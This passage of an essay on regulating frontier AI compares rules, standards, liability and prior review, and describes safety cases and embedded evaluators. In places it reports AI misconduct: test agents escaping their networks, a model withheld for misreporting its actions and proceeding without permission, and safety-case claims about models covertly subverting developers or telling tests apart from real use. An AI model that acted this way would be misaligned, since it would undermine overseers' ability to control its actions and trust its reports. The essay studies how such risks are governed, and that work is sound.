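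Ball and Ramakrishnan think that no property of a model makes a good trigger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but it almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Giving such a model more time to think also improves its answers without further training, and a threshold based on training compute does not measure this improvement.

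They add that training is hard to define. A developer may use one model to generate data for another, restart a failed run from an earlier point, or let a model keep learning after release. Lawmakers would have to decide which of these count. American states might decide differently, so the same model could be covered in one state but not in another.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover companies, for example those that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research and development. Whether a firm is covered then has to be decided only once a year, for perhaps ten firms, and the answer seldom changes. Such a law can also regulate things that aren't properties of any model, such as the network that agents escaped from or the computers that hold the weights. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay were largely about things like these, so they support the case for covering companies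 more strongly than the examples Ball and Ramakrishnan had in 2025.

A law that covers companies still has to distinguish between models. A large developer may release a tiny model for translating menus, and nobody wants a full safety assessment of it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some duties may still depend on a model's properties. Spending is also a proxy. If training becomes cheap enough, a firm below the spending limit could build a dangerous model, and the law would not cover it, for the same reason that a compute threshold did not cover o1-mini.

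A relative compute threshold would keep the number of new models covered each year constant. If the law covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, a regulator could expect about 15 new ones a year, while a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover a growing number each year. But a developer would need to know the size of its rivals' largest runs to tell whether the law applied. A model could also stop being covered because someone else had trained a bigger one, even though the first model had become no less dangerous.

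### How long an AI rule lasts

Rapid change in AI limits how often some rules can apply before they go out of date. Kumar and Manning cite growth in training computation of four to five times a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of today's largest training run would be a tenth the size of the largest run in 17 to 20 months. Growth may have slowed. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If training runs grew only that fast, the threshold would take 30 months to fall to a tenth of the largest run.

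An agency can raise a compute threshold, but according to the Institute for Law & AI's paper, even an amendment usually needs public consultation, and White House review of an important one typically adds several months. Raising the threshold may also not be enough. In the 1990s the United States restricted supercomputer exports based on how many million operations the machines could perform per second. The Clinton administration had to raise the limit repeatedly as ordinary computers improved. Eventually the measure itself stopped being useful, and for several years the controls had little effect. An agency that could only raise or lower a compute threshold would have the same problem if training compute stopped being a good indicator of what models can do.

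Tests go out of date even faster. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the material had appeared in the model's training data, so it built a replacement from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. If a law had named the original test, a regulator could have learned from the score that Astra was very capable, but not whether the next model was more dangerous.

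Companies' own rules have not lasted long. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI's safety framework had committed it to pause development once a model reached the critical level. Astra was the first model to trigger that commitment, and OpenAI announced the same month that it would revise the framework. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It did so because it was unwilling to stop while its rivals carried on, not because the technology had made the rule obsolete. A law that bound all of them would not have that problem.

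A duty to report a break-in should last much longer than a compute threshold, because the duty doesn't depend on how anyone trains a model. The table combines rough guesses about how often each question arises and how long an answer would stay useful.

| Subject of the rule | Uses a year | Years it stays current | Total uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an incident report must contain | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
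| How to isolate a research workload | 500 | 2 | 1,000 |
| When to assess a model's risks | 45 | 5 | 225 |
| Pass mark on a named hacking test | 15 | 0.5 | 7 or 8 |

Suppose each rule costs $1 million more to write than a standard and saves $25,000 in lawyers' and engineers' time each time it applies. It then has to apply 40 times to pay for itself. The first three rules would do so even if their total uses were only a fifth of the guesses in the table. The pass mark would save less than $200,000 before it went out of date. These calculations leave out any effect that the choice between a rule and a standard has on the harm models cause.

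A legislature could make the pass mark more likely to pay off by writing the duty to test into the statute and letting an agency replace the test. If each replacement cost $100,000, it would pay for itself after four models, and seven or eight would be tested with it. Someone will still have to reconsider whether the test measures the right thing for Astra's successors, as OpenAI had to for Astra.

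## When decisions are few and the stakes are high

A pass mark that applies to only seven or eight models before it goes out of date wastes money if all it saves is lawyers' and engineers' time, but it would justify almost any expense if it prevented one catastrophe. Even so, higher stakes have surprisingly little effect on the choice between a rule and a standard in Kaplow's model, so the number of decisions still matters when each could do enormous damage. The stakes matter a great deal more if some of his assumptions are dropped.

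### A solvent a thousand times as dangerous

If the harm and the costs of care in the solvent example were a thousand times larger, an accident would cause either $500 million or $4.5 billion of harm, and full treatment would cost $38 million instead of $38,000. Knowing which harm figure is right would be worth $11 million to each firm. Legal work would still cost $1,000 to look up a rule, $15,000 for advice about a standard, and an extra $50,000 to apply a standard in court.

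At the original stakes, firms went without advice about the standard, and a rule saved $10,000 per act by leading them to better decisions. Now every firm buys the advice, learns what a court would decide, and treats its solvent as it would under a rule. The rule saves only $14,000 per act on advice, plus $500 in court. Raising the stakes a thousandfold has therefore increased the saving per act only from $10,500 to $14,500, and a rule is now cheaper than a standard if there are at least 69 acts, down from 96.

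The algebra shows why the saving stops growing. A firm that takes advice only under a rule gains I − cᵣ from having the rule. It would have taken advice under the standard too if I had been more than cₛ, so for this firm I must be less than cₛ, and

I − cᵣ < cₛ − cᵣ = c.

The gain from better guidance is therefore always less than c, the extra price of advice about a standard. Once I exceeds cₛ, firms take advice under either a rule or a standard, so the rule saves c and the size of I no longer affects the comparison.

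A frontier developer is in this position, because a legal opinion costs very little compared with a large training run. If the model were complete, a legislature could choose the form of the law by comparing k with a few legal bills, without considering the size of a possible catastrophe.

Kaplow adds that more important conduct deserves more effort at every stage. In the original example, tests costing $100,000 saved each firm $200, so they were worth running only if there were more than 500 firms. If the stakes are a thousand times higher, the tests save each firm $200,000 and are worth running for just one. This applies to courts as well as legislatures, so higher stakes tend to raise k, c and e together. If all three rise tenfold, the number of acts at which a rule becomes cheaper doesn't change.

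### Advice that leaves some doubt

This result depends on firms being able to pay for an accurate prediction of what a court will decide. If nobody can predict that at any price, firms have to act without knowing, and a rule saves each of them nearly all of the $11 million. If the rule costs $1 million more to write than a standard, the savings from the first act then cover the difference.

Stakes matter again if legal advice is even slightly unreliable. Suppose the best lawyers can give a firm 90 per cent of the benefit of knowing the law. The remaining doubt would cost $1,100 per act at the original stakes and $1.1 million at the higher stakes, which is still more than the extra cost of writing the rule. With few past decisions to go on, a lawyer advising on "reasonable care" in the release of a frontier model would probably leave more doubt than that.

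Publishing a rule makes the law certain even when the danger is still unknown. If lawyers can't predict the court's decision because nobody knows how harmful the solvent is, the legislature doesn't know either. Suppose it guesses, with an even chance of being right. When it guesses that the solvent is mild, firms put it in the ordinary waste, at an average total cost of $50 million per act. When it guesses that the solvent is dangerous, they pay $38 million for full treatment. The average across the two guesses is $44 million. Without the rule, firms unsure of the danger would have chosen the sealed drums, at an average cost of $35 million.

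A rule based on a guess is therefore $9 million per act worse than a standard that gives firms no guidance. Leaving aside the much smaller legal costs, the legislature has to be right at least 72.5 per cent of the time for its rule to do better. Kaplow's comparison assumes that the legislature gets the rule right.

### More harm than a company can pay for

Kaplow also assumes that firms pay for all the harm they do. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed what happens when they can't. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of harm like one that does $30,000, because either would take everything. Shavell also gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets, whose nuclear plant could cause losses in the billions. The company may build a plant it shouldn't, and it may spend too little on the plant's safety.

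Capped liability also reduces what a firm will pay to know the law. Take a firm with $500,000 in assets and the original solvent, which does either $500,000 or $4.5 million of harm. The firm would lose $500,000 in both cases, so it puts the solvent in the ordinary waste and has no reason to spend even $1,000 finding out which kind it has. It would do the same with a free copy of the rule, because it has no reason to obey it, so making the law clearer would not help. Society would gain $26,000 per act if the firm learned the truth and acted on it, but the firm would gain nothing.

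Shavell found that the incentive to take care fades more slowly under negligence than under strict liability, because a firm that takes proper care avoids liability under negligence, while under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model carries a 1 per cent risk of doing $1 trillion of harm, and that safeguards costing $1 billion would halve the risk. The safeguards would reduce expected harm by $5 billion, so a developer ought to adopt them. The table shows how much they would save developers of different sizes in expected damages.

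| Developer's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $150 billion | $0.75 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $250 billion | $1.25 billion | $2.5 billion |

Under either kind of liability, the smallest developer skips the safeguards and the largest adopts them. The middle one adopts them only under negligence, and only if it knows that courts will treat them as sufficient.

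Negligence does worse on the question of whether to release the model at all, and most frontier decisions are of this kind. Suppose the release would bring the developer $2 billion in revenue and benefit nobody else. Even with the safeguards, society would lose $4 billion on average. Under negligence, the largest developer would still release the model, because it could pay for the safeguards, keep the remaining $1 billion and owe nothing after a catastrophe. Strict liability would stop the largest developer, because its expected damages would exceed that $1 billion, but would not stop the two smaller ones.

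Liability insurance is only a partial remedy. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover would spend seven-tenths of the premium on losses they would never have borne, so many people in that position will not buy it. A government can make insurance compulsory, as many do for drivers. That discourages activities that aren't worth their risk, but the effect on care depends on what the insurer can observe. If the insurer in Shavell's nuclear example can't tell how well the company trains its operators, the company has less reason to train them. An AI company's insurer could check fairly easily that a test environment has no internet connection, but it would have more trouble judging whether managers had taken an ambiguous test result seriously. Insurance also can't fully cover $1 trillion of harm if a claim that large would bankrupt the insurer.

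The government can also punish the dangerous act itself. Richard Posner (2010), Ehrlich's co-author in 1974, points out in *Regulation (Agencies) versus Litigation (Courts)* that the right penalty for creating a risk is normally lighter than the one for causing an injury. The firm with $500,000 could never pay $4.5 million in damages. But if inspectors caught every breach, a fine of $40,000 for disposing of the dangerous solvent without full treatment, whether in drums or in the ordinary waste, would persuade it to pay for the treatment. If they caught one in ten, a fine of $400,000 would have the same effect, and the firm could pay that too. The rule would then change what the firm does, though it had no effect when the firm only had to fear a lawsuit.

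Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether those who do harm could pay for it, whether they would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Frontier developers know more about their models than any regulator does, which favours liability. Their limited assets and the difficulty of suing after a catastrophe favour regulation. The number of decisions mainly affects running costs, which are likely to matter least of the four for a technology that could do $1 trillion of damage.

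### Charging for near misses

A court could try to overcome the limit that a defendant's assets place on damages by awarding higher damages for small accidents that might have been catastrophes. Ordinary damages for the break-ins of summer 2026 would cover the harm they caused, but not the risk that the next one would be far worse.

Suppose each time a developer fails to isolate a test properly, there is a 1 per cent chance of a break-in that does $10 million of harm and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion. The expected harm from catastrophe is $100 million per failure. A developer with $50 billion expects to pay only $5 million of that. If a court added $9.5 billion to the damages for every small break-in, the developer would bear the full expected cost of its carelessness, and it would have the money to pay.

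But somebody has to estimate the 1 in 10,000 figure. If the true figure is 1 in 100,000, the extra charge should be $950 million, and no court could tell from a single break-in which estimate was right. A legislature can't write a good rule because it doesn't know the true figure, and a judge in the middle of a lawsuit wouldn't know it either.

Penalties of this size would also give companies a strong reason to keep quiet about incidents. Developers disclosed the break-ins of 2026 themselves, and they might have been less open if doing so could have cost them several billion dollars. A duty to report, with a separate penalty for not reporting, would help, but only if outsiders had some chance of discovering an unreported incident. The method also works only for catastrophes that resemble smaller accidents. Lawsuits over escaped test agents give a developer little reason to worry about a model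 helping someone make a biological weapon if no smaller accident of that kind has happened yet.

### The case that never comes to court

If 20 frontier decisions each carry a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe, there is a 98 per cent chance that none of them will cause one. No court will then have ruled on what reasonable care requires to prevent a catastrophe. The lack of a ruling was an advantage for the rare solvent, because it spared everyone the expense of an investigation. Here it means that developers could make all 20 decisions without finding out what the law expects of them.

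In the other 2 per cent of cases, the first judgment comes after the disaster that the law was meant to prevent. If a model escaped human control, as some researchers fear it might, there may be no courts left. After a smaller catastrophe, courts would still exist but might be unable to work out who was responsible. If an attacker used three companies' models and a textbook to make a weapon, for example, a court would have trouble dividing the blame. Richard Posner describes a similar problem with radiation that raises the number of cancers in a population when no one can tell which patients it made ill. He thinks class actions, which combine the claims of everyone exposed, could in principle solve that problem. But he could not see how penalties after the event could have protected the economy from the financial crisis of 2008.

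Richard Posner considers regulating in advance "strongly indicated" where an activity can cause catastrophic injury. Even if lawsuits prevented 99 per cent of building collapses and criminal penalties prevented only 10 per cent of drug offences, the remaining collapses might do more harm than the remaining drug offences. Building codes could therefore be worth having even though the lawsuits work well. He adds that lawsuits are least likely to deter where the possible injury is greatest, because injurers are then least able to pay.

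His argument is about when to enforce the law, though people sometimes read it as an argument for rules. Regulators can enforce either rules or standards in advance. Building codes are mostly rules, while American drug regulators apply the broad standards of safety and efficacy to each new drug. High stakes are a strong reason to enforce the law before an accident happens, but they don't determine whether that law should be a detailed code or a general duty that a reviewer applies to each model.

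### Care under a vague duty

Even when the parties can pay and the courts are working, a vague duty can lead firms to take the wrong amount of care. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, model a firm that doesn't know where a court will draw the line. Let x be the amount of risk the firm runs, L(x) the harm it can expect to cause, and F(x) the probability that a court will find x too risky and make the firm pay for all the harm. At the level of risk that is best for society, x*, a small increase in risk changes the firm's expected profit by

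[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*).

The first term is the part of the additional harm that the firm expects to escape paying for, which tempts it to be careless. The second is the cost of a higher chance of losing in court, which makes it cautious. If the expression is positive, the firm takes too much risk, and if it is negative, too little. The second term grows with L, so a large possible harm pushes the firm towards excessive caution.

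Suppose a developer's model has a 1 per cent chance of doing $100 billion of harm, so that the expected harm is $1 billion. If the harm occurred, a court would be 30 per cent likely to find the developer's current safeguards inadequate. Further safeguards would reduce the expected harm by only $20 million but lower the chance of losing in court to 20 per cent. The developer's expected damages would fall from $300 million to $196 million, so it would pay up to $104 million for an improvement worth $20 million to everyone else.

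If the developer can pay only $10 billion, the same safeguards save it $10.4 million, so it would not buy them for $15 million, even though they are worth more than that to society. High stakes can therefore make a company too careful if it can pay for the damage and not careful enough if it can't, and no developer could pay for the largest catastrophes.

Courts can't easily correct this by changing the damages. Economists have traditionally recommended a penalty of three times the harm if only one offender in three pays. Calfee and Craswell show that this is too much when careless firms already pay for all the harm they cause, and that the right multiple may even be less than one. If a negligent firm pays only for the additional harm its carelessness caused, the remedy Kaplow credits to Kahan, it no longer has a reason to take excessive care. But when the standard is uncertain, the firm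 can still hope to escape liability, so it takes too little care.

A vague law can also hurt firms that care only about their average results. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), this happens when officials are more likely to pursue larger violations. A regulator with a small staff would likely do so.

*Probabilistic Compliance*, an article on how firms choose their legal positions, is more favourable to clear laws. It argues that firms tend to take more compliant positions when the law is less uncertain, and that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. In Kaplow's model, firms use advice to match their care to the danger. Real firms may also use it to learn how close they can come to breaking the law. If they do, a regulator shouldn't assume that heavy spending on lawyers reduces the danger.

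### Which is more likely to be right

A rule and a standard for the same decision may lead to different outcomes, and when a catastrophe is possible, that difference matters more than any legal costs. Neither approach is always more accurate. An agency writing a rule can employ specialists and take its time, while judges are generalists who depend on what the parties tell them. But a rule can reflect only what was known when it was written, whereas a reviewer applying a standard in August 2026 could have asked for the test that OpenAI designed after the Hugging Face break-in.

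The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer model courts and regulators that both make mistakes about which precautions a firm should take. They find that it can be efficient for regulation to replace lawsuits, so that a firm that satisfies the regulator can't be sued. This holds when the activity's value to society exceeds the expected harm from a firm taking too few precautions. That condition is plausible for most products, but people disagree about whether frontier models meet it, so the result gives only weak support for protecting developers from lawsuits in return for following a rule.

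### Twenty decisions

The accuracy of frontier decisions can matter far more than the legal costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a law will govern 20 frontier decisions before it goes out of date. A rule costs $20 million more to write than a standard, but the standard costs $500,000 more per decision in advice and application combined. The rule would have to govern 40 decisions to pay for itself. With only 20, the standard saves $10 million, as the cost model predicts for rare conduct.

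Now suppose a bad decision could do $100 billion of harm, and the rule reduces the chance of this by 0.1 percentage points per decision. The rule then reduces expected harm by $100 million per decision, or $2 billion in all, which is 200 times the $10 million that the standard saves. If the rule is badly written and raises the risk by the same amount, it adds $2 billion of expected harm instead. In either case, the rule's effect on risk matters far more to the choice of law than the $10 million.

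The 0.1 percentage point figure is made up, so the table shows how much a rule would have to reduce the risk of each decision to make up for its higher legal costs.

| Assumption changed | Legal costs saved by the standard | Reduction in risk needed per decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| Rule costs $200 million more to write | $190 million | about 1 in 10,500 |
| Harm is $1 billion | $10 million | 1 in 2,000 |
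| Both | $190 million | about 1 in 105 |

The assumed reduction is 1 in 1,000, so the rule is worth its cost in every row but the last. Legal costs determine the choice only if the rule is very expensive and the worst outcome is a large industrial accident, or if the risk was tiny to begin with. A rule can't remove more risk than there is, so someone who believes that each decision has less than a 1 in 200,000 chance of doing $100 billion of harm should prefer the cheaper standard, even if the rule would work perfectly. Many of the people who oppose strict AI laws think the risk is very small, and for them Kaplow's comparison of legal costs is still the right one.

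The example also assumes that a rule can go wrong only on safety, but an accurate law has to let safe models through as well as stop dangerous ones. Suppose the rule delays two of the 20 decisions for no good reason, and each delay costs $1.5 billion in lost medical research, software and other benefits. The $3 billion loss is greater than the $2 billion gain in safety.

Lawmakers will rarely know in advance whether a rule will turn out well or badly. If the only possibilities are a gain of $2 billion and a loss of $2 billion, the rule is the better choice when its chance of turning out well is above 50.25 per cent. The standard's $10 million advantage in legal costs raises that threshold only a quarter of a percentage point above even odds. But this calculation doesn't show whether the rule's chance is that high, and Eric Posner could fairly say that a legislature this uncertain is still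 guessing.

The legislature can at least pay for research to reduce the guesswork. With a 60 per cent chance that the rule will turn out well, adopting it straight away is worth about $390 million more than the standard, on average. If a study could show beforehand whether the rule would work, the legislature could adopt it only if it would, and the average gain over the standard would rise to about $1.19 billion. The study is therefore worth up to $800 million, even though the law will govern only 20 decisions. The regulatory impact analyses that Johnson and Muehlmann examined cost $570,000 on average.

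## Reviewing each decision before it is carried out

A legislature that can't yet write a good rule can require prior review instead of leaving everything to later lawsuits. Developers must then ask for approval before each training run or release, and a reviewer decides each request under a broad test, such as whether the model is acceptably safe. The test is a standard because nobody works out what it requires of a particular model until that model comes up for review. The developer still gets its answer before it acts, as Kaplow noted of licences. In his algebra, though, every case-by-case decision comes after an accident, so it doesn't cover prior review.

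### The price of looking at everything

In Kaplow's model, the extra cost of applying a standard instead of a rule is the number of acts, multiplied by the probability that an act causes an accident, multiplied by the extra cost of judging each accident under a standard. The probability matters because a court considers an act only if it causes an accident, whereas someone reviewing acts beforehand considers all of them. Suppose 10,000 firms each dispose of solvent once, and one disposal in a hundred causes an accident. If a standard adds $50,000 to the cost of judging each accident, courts spend an extra $5 million. Reviewing all 10,000 disposals beforehand, at $50,000 each, would cost $500 million.

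Let r be the amount by which reviewing one act costs more than checking it against a rule, counting the developer's expenses as well as the reviewer's. A rule then costs more than prior review when

k > nr.

In the earlier example of 20 frontier decisions, a rule cost $20 million more to write than a standard, so review is cheaper than the rule if r is less than $1 million. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, charged applicants about $300 an hour for its staff's time in 2024. At that rate, $1 million pays for about 3,300 hours, or about two people's work for a year. With 500 decisions instead of 20, the limit falls to $40,000, which pays for less than a month of one person's work.

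The developer also has to wait. If a day's delay costs $10 million and a review takes d days longer than checking a rule, the rule costs more when

k > n(r + $10 million × d).

A delay of 2.4 hours, a tenth of a day, then costs $1 million per decision. That uses up the whole saving even if the review itself is free.

If somebody could write an equally good rule and apply it at once, the rule would nearly always be cheaper than a review. A review is worth its cost only if it prevents enough harm. The table shows how much a review would have to reduce the risk of a $100 billion catastrophe to cover its cost, compared with letting the decision go ahead unexamined. The figures assume that the review costs $1 million and each day of waiting costs $10 million.

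| Wait | Cost per decision | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 day | $11 million | about 1 in 9,100 |
| 11 days | $111 million | about 1 in 900 |
| 30 days | $301 million | about 1 in 330 |
| 10 months | about $3 billion | about 1 in 33 |

OpenAI's halt to training in September 2026 lasted 11 days. The US government asks to see a new model for up to 30 days before release, and the American drug regulator aims to review an ordinary application within ten months.

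Nobody outside the companies knows how much a day's delay costs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security standards caused "significant costs and delays" to OpenAI's research. Rivals gain some of what a delayed developer loses, so the cost to society may be lower than the cost to the developer. OpenAI complained that it had halted training to its competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A review that made every developer wait equally would remove much of that complaint. Developers would also lose less if reviewers worked while the developers were still running their own tests.

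Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose one frontier decision in 100 is dangerous, with a 10 per cent chance of doing $100 billion of harm. Reviewers catch 80 per cent of the dangerous decisions, which the developer then fixes, but they also wrongly hold up 10 per cent of the safe ones. Each hold, whether justified or not, lasts 60 days and costs $600 million. On average, review prevents $80 million of expected harm per decision, and holds cost about $64 million. The remaining $16 million has to cover the review itself and the delay to every decision while it is reviewed. At $10 million a day, that delay can last no more than about a day and a half. If reviewers wrongly hold up 20 per cent of the safe decisions, holds cost about $124 million per decision, more than the harm that review prevents. Review is affordable because there are few frontier decisions, but it is worthwhile only if reviewers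 are quick and accurate enough.

### Reactors, drugs and viruses

Nuclear licensing, like frontier AI, involves few decisions, and each is expensive. In January 2023 the NRC certified a small reactor designed by NuScale, only the seventh design it had ever certified. NuScale said it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing the application, and the technical review took about three and a half years. A certified design works like a rule, because anyone who builds it can rely on the certification instead of proving the design safe again. NuScale later developed a more powerful version, which needed another review.

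In January 2022 the NRC denied an application from another reactor company, Oklo, because Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and safety systems. However, the NRC had licensed the second reactor at Three Mile Island in February 1978, and 13 months later the core partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The presidential commission that investigated the accident criticised the NRC for concentrating on equipment and very large failures while neglecting operators and smaller failures.

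The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides more cases, and decides them faster. It approved 50 new drugs in 2024. In the 2025 fiscal year, a company paid a fee of about $4.3 million for an application that included clinical data. Once the FDA accepts an application for review, it aims to decide within ten months, or six if the application is urgent. Twenty frontier reviews at that price would cost $86 million, more than four times what the rule in the example cost to write. But each review would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of a $100 billion catastrophe by 1 in 23,000 and caused no delay.

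The FDA reviews new drugs in stages, and only some stages require its explicit approval. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first submit its plans, and it may go ahead after 30 days unless the FDA objects. The first trials have few participants, so the public has little at stake. The company cannot sell the drug, however, until the FDA explicitly approves it.

The FDA can withhold approval, but it has approved drugs it shouldn't have. It approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and Merck, the manufacturer, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Millions of people had taken it by then. When the FDA is too slow, the victims are harder to identify, because nobody records who died because a drug was approved a year late.

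The American review of research on enhanced pathogens had the fewest cases. From 2017, a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services examined proposals for experiments that might make a potential pandemic virus more transmissible or more deadly. By 2022 it had reviewed only three projects. The panel could advise the agency that would fund the work but could not reject a project, and it saw only the projects that the agency sent. Agency officials had to judge whether an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to create such a pathogen, and GAO reported in 2023 that the department had never explained this phrase.

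Staff at the National Institutes of Health concluded that the policy didn't cover a grant for research on bat coronaviruses, partly carried out in Wuhan, so the agency did not refer it. The grant later became notorious, and people still argue about whether the staff were right. Either way, three reviews in five years could mean that such research is rare or that officials weren't referring it. If AI developers decided for themselves which training runs were important enough to send to a reviewer, a low number of reviews would be just as hard to interpret.

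### How a safety case works

Most proposals for reviewing frontier models rely on safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Several safety-critical industries already use safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them for decisions to develop a model as well as to deploy it. The developer writes the case, so the burden is on the developer to show that the model is safe enough, not on the reviewer to prove that it's dangerous.

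A safety case starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, is examining claims of this kind at OpenAI. The main question is whether OpenAI's models could work against their developers' intentions without anyone noticing. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the four claims Apollo will assess: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it in use within the company, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Evidence for the first claim would come from training data and records of what earned a reward, and evidence for the third from logs of what employees' models did.

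A reviewer has to check both the evidence for each claim and whether the claims together support the conclusion. If the conclusion depends on four independent claims, each 90 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is only about 66 per cent. Confidence rises, however, when safeguards back one another up. Three independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in 1,000. But if there is a 2 per cent chance that the model can tell a test from real use, and this defeats all three safeguards, the chance of total failure is at least 1 in 50. A reviewer who multiplied the three failure rates would underestimate that chance by a factor of at least 20.

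A tidy argument can also leave out the hazard that matters. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had failed to deal with the hazard that probably caused the fire.

For AI, much of the evidence is weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to know whether test results are very informative outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that evaluations are becoming less accurate as the systems become more complex. A model that behaves well in 10,000 test runs may behave differently with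 other tools or a longer task, whereas an engineer who bends an aircraft wing until it breaks can be fairly confident about the next wing.

### Vetoes inside OpenAI

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match. Requiring documentation before a run continues is useful because a developer that pauses partway through can test what it has so far, much as a drug company does between trials.

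Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers should read the safety case and each should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. These managers include the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. All of them work for OpenAI, which wants to carry out the run, and the research lead may have proposed it. OpenAI tries to counter this by making the managers in charge of a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

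The guidelines apply only to RL training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they don't cover deployment inside or outside the company. In November, OpenAI described a fuller process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which requires one safety review before a model moves from training to use by employees and another before it is released to customers. It is less clear who can refuse approval at these later stages. The company's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders, may review the decisions. But under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group only makes recommendations, which senior management can reject. A committee of the board provides oversight.

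Managers have sometimes refused to release a model. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was less truthful than its predecessor in telling users what it had done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the decision but notes that the previous Astra was less than a month old, so OpenAI could skip a version without much harm. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base. The decision would have been a harder test of its managers if it had set the company back a year.

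OpenAI has also greatly increased the number of approvals it needs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November every research workload in which a model acts as an agent had to be linked to an approved safety case. If there are 500 such workloads a year, senior managers can't give each one the attention they would give to a large training run. They will probably approve whole classes of similar workloads in advance, and each of those approvals would be a rule.

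### Evaluators with a desk in the building

A reviewer who sees only the developer's evidence can miss what the developer missed or left out. Suppose a model does something alarming in one run out of 1,000. An evaluator who reads 100 runs picked at random has a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and the chance is higher if the company picks the runs. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to address this with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's.

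Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

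OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run, a narrower task than the survey it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and cannot publish its results on models that stay inside the company. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In thezvi's view, these are credible partners doing useful work, but their access falls well short of an employee's. They can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, can speak only to certain people, and won't check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

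The companies and evaluators have also argued about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, although Amodei had promised in September that they could publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic disputes that this describes all its discussions. It says evaluators it already knows control their own conclusions, while it keeps the right to approve reports by new ones. Apollo's agreement is a compromise under which OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can report what employees said only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

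Embedded evaluators are closer to auditors than to the NRC. Neither company has announced that an evaluator could stop a training run or a release. The evaluators can only report, so what happens next depends on who reads the report and what those readers can do about it. Evaluators also arrive with a fixed list of questions and leave after a few weeks or months, and the developer will probably make several frontier decisions in that time.

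### What governments can require before release

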